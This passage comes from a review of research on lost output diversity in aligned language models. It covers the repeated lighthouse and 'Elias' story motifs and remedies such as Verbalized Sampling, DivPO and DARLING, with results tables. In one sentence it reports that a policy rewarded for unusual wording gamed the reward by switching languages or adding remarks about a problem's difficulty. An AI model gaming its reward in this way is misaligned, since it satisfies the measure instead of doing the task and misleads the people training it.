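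Two other experiments suggest the opposite. In *What Makes an Ideal Quote?* (2026), 100 judges chose between two quotations that both suited a passage. One came from a system designed to find novel quotations, and the judges picked it 78% of the time and the other 17% of the time. Because the other quotation came from a different system, the two may have differed in more than novelty. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) analyses crowd preferences between texts by popular language models. Texts that a language model scored as more novel did slightly better, but the result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054).

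These experiments cover poems, quotations and prose, and none had raters compare a familiar proof with a correct but unfamiliar one. A preference for novelty in writing might not carry over to research, because a rater can enjoy a surprising quotation immediately but may reasonably doubt a new argument they can't follow.

The reward model may also add a bias that the raters didn't have. *StoryAlign* (2026) reports that existing reward models are much worse at choosing between a human-written story and a model-written one than between two model-written stories, because they tend to favour the model-written one. However, the test counts the human story as better in every mixed pair, which may not always be true.

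### Elias and the lighthouse

Even a small amount of data may have a large effect on what a model writes. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. They gave each model five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times each. Of the stories, 88.3% contained at least one word from a list of 11. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, compared with 0.09% of 272,600 human stories from a Reddit writing forum. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

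The models were more alike in using the lighthouse than in their character names. Gemini usually used Elias, GPT used Mara and Olmo used Elara, while Claude rarely used any of the three.

Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the source of the words. They compared the generated stories with 2,700 contemporary novels and with the fiction in Olmo 3's public training data, which they identified with a classifier. These are some of the rates per million words.

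| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The names are much more common in the post-training stories than in novels, but far rarer than in the models' own stories. Of the 78,958 post-training stories, 3,053 (3.9%) contain any of the 11 words. The share is 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. This increase is why Hamilton and Mimno point to preference data and alignment algorithms, although 2,092 of the 3,053 stories are in the fine-tuning data.

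A modest preference could produce an effect this large. Suppose a reference model writes lighthouse stories 4% of the time. Raising that to 88% means multiplying the odds of a lighthouse story by about 180. With β at 0.1, the best policy would reach 88% if lighthouse stories won 63% of their comparisons with other stories.

But the tracing doesn't show that this happened. For preference pairs, Hamilton and Mimno counted words only in the accepted answer, while DPO learns from the difference between the accepted and rejected answers. If the rejected stories contained just as many lighthouses, the pairs wouldn't train the model to write more of them. The 4% may also be the wrong baseline. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about existing characters, not answers to a bare request for a story. Lighthouses could be much more common among stories that answer such a request.

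Nobody retrained Olmo without the 3,053 stories to see whether the lighthouse disappeared, and the training data of the other three models is secret. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that alignment steers models towards the safest stories in the data, because much of the rest involves copyrighted characters or adult content, but they leave this for later work.

### Asking for several answers at once

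The simplest remedy leaves the model alone and changes the request. In Verbalized Sampling, the method that gives the paper by Zhang and colleagues its title, the user

1. asks for several answers, usually five, each with a probability;
2. tells the model to sample them from the full distribution, or only from its tails, for instance from answers with a probability below 10%;
3. uses the whole set, or draws one answer from it.

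Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model has one typical response to each prompt. That response is a single joke when the prompt is "Tell me a joke about coffee", but a varied list when the prompt asks for five jokes with their probabilities. They prove that even a fully collapsed model could reproduce the reference model's distribution this way if it states the right probabilities. When asked for US states, Claude 4 Sonnet stated probabilities close to the states' frequencies in a public pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

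Across poems, stories and jokes, the method increased embedding diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking for one answer at a time. People who rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) also rated its outputs as more varied.

| | One at a time | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

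For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. An outside test in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also suggests that the probabilities may add little. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage within 100 answers when the user's message asked for a plain list, and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt, which goes in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message). Most of that gap came from the placement, since a plain request for a list in the system prompt reached only 76.3%.

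The basic version of the method lowered the quality of creative writing somewhat, though less in larger models. Versions that prompted the model to think first, or to produce answers over several turns, improved quality in the larger models. Generating five answers also takes more time and computation than generating one.

The extra variety can improve training data. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition maths problems with each kind of prompt, then fine-tuned smaller models on them. Before this training, the smaller models averaged 32.8% on three maths benchmarks. Their average rose to 36.1% with problems from Verbalized Sampling and 34.3% with problems from plain lists, but fell to 30.6% with the repetitive problems written one at a time.

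After DPO, Tülu's poems had 24% of the base model's diversity when researchers asked for them one at a time, but about 67% with Verbalized Sampling, so much of the missing variety was still available from the trained model. This doesn't show whether the method would uncover ideas that the base model never had, since its stated aim is to recover the base model's distribution.

### Preferring the rarer good answer

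If raters' choices favour typical answers, a developer can select training pairs that favour unusual ones. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, do this with a method called DivPO. For each prompt, it

1. samples a pool of answers and scores them with a reward model;
2. puts answers near the top of the range of scores in one group and answers near the bottom in another;
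3. takes the most unusual answer in the top group as the preferred one;
4. takes the most ordinary answer in the bottom group as the rejected one, then trains on the pair with the usual DPO loss.

The setting ρ determines how wide the groups are. At 0%, the method picks the best and worst answers, as ordinary DPO would. At 30%, an answer counts as good if its score is in the top 30% of the range. An answer counts as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if it contains rare words, or if another language model rates it as different.

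In the first test, Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a name, a city of birth and an occupation. It used the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. They measured variety as the number of different values divided by the number of valid answers, averaged over the three attributes. Variety fell from 24% to 9% when they trained the model with DPO on its own fresh outputs, but rose to 54% with DivPO. Nearly all answers from both trained models were in the right format, and a reward model gave the two sets of answers similar scores.

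In a second task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, but their reward model score was 6.4% lower. The gain in diversity was smaller for complete stories. When the original Llama model wrote paragraphs from these lists, those based on DivPO's lists contained 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's and scored about 2% lower. All these measures count words or names, so they don't show that the stories had more varied plots.

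### Rewarding quality and diversity together

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, build diversity into the reward itself. Their method, DARLING, modifies GRPO in three steps:

1. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and a reward model or checker scores each one.
2. A classifier decides which answers mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it.
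3. The algorithm multiplies quality by diversity and uses the product as the reward.

Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a maths problem. Five are correct and use the same method, one is correct and uses a different method, and two are wrong in different ways. Each of the five similar solutions gets a reward of 3/7, or 0.43, and the unusual one gets 1. The wrong answers get 0, however unusual they are. As with the exploration bonuses described earlier, the policy still has to produce the unusual solution before it can be rewarded for it.

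Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts. The table shows its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the number of distinct answers it gave on NoveltyBench, a test of variety.

| | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
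| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

DARLING kept the starting model's variety while improving its answers more than GRPO did. But more than half of its lead over GRPO in win rate may come from a separate change, which is that DARLING doesn't divide the advantages by their standard deviation. That division exaggerates meaningless differences when a group's scores are close together. The diversity result is also slightly biased in DARLING's favour, because its classifier learned from the same human labels as the one NoveltyBench uses to count distinct answers.

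On four maths competitions, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the method improved both accuracy and coverage.

| | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| GRPO | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| DARLING | 26.9% | 61.0% |

This is encouraging evidence that rewarding different solutions can widen the range of problems a model solves, although some crossings in earlier experiments appeared only after more than 128 attempts. The result depends heavily on how "different" is defined. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual wording instead of unusual meaning, the policy often earned the reward by switching languages or adding remarks about how hard the problem was, and its pass@1 fell below GRPO's.

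They found only a small loss in quality. On a set of hard prompts, DARLING won 31.1% of comparisons and GRPO 33.9%, a gap within the margin of error. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) later applied DARLING and DivPO to Qwen3-8B and found a larger loss. DARLING, trained on the kind of data its designers used, cut accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU from 82% to 55%, though its average over seven tests hardly changed. DivPO produced more varied answers than DARLING and raised the seven-test average from 62.9% to 66.2%. The paper promotes a rival method, so these results may not reflect the best settings for DARLING or DivPO.

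That rival, MoDA, uses mode-conditioned training, in which the same model answers each prompt under six numbered roles. An answer that passes a quality threshold earns a bonus for differing from the nearest of the other five. Without a role number, the model gives ordinary single answers. Average embedding distance across four benchmarks rose from 0.164 to 0.419.

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards tokens that lead to states a small network can't yet predict, so the bonus fades as those states become familiar. On summaries by a 2-billion-parameter model, this recovered 37% of the variety of wording that ordinary RLHF had removed, but only 18% of the variety of meaning, without lowering the reward model's score.

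Mode-conditioned training had its weakest result on the benchmark closest to discovery, in which a model reads a set of earlier scientific papers and proposes the title and abstract of a plausible next one. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B's embedding distance rose only from 0.155 to 0.176 after the training, and the quality score of its proposals fell from 4.25 to 3.96.
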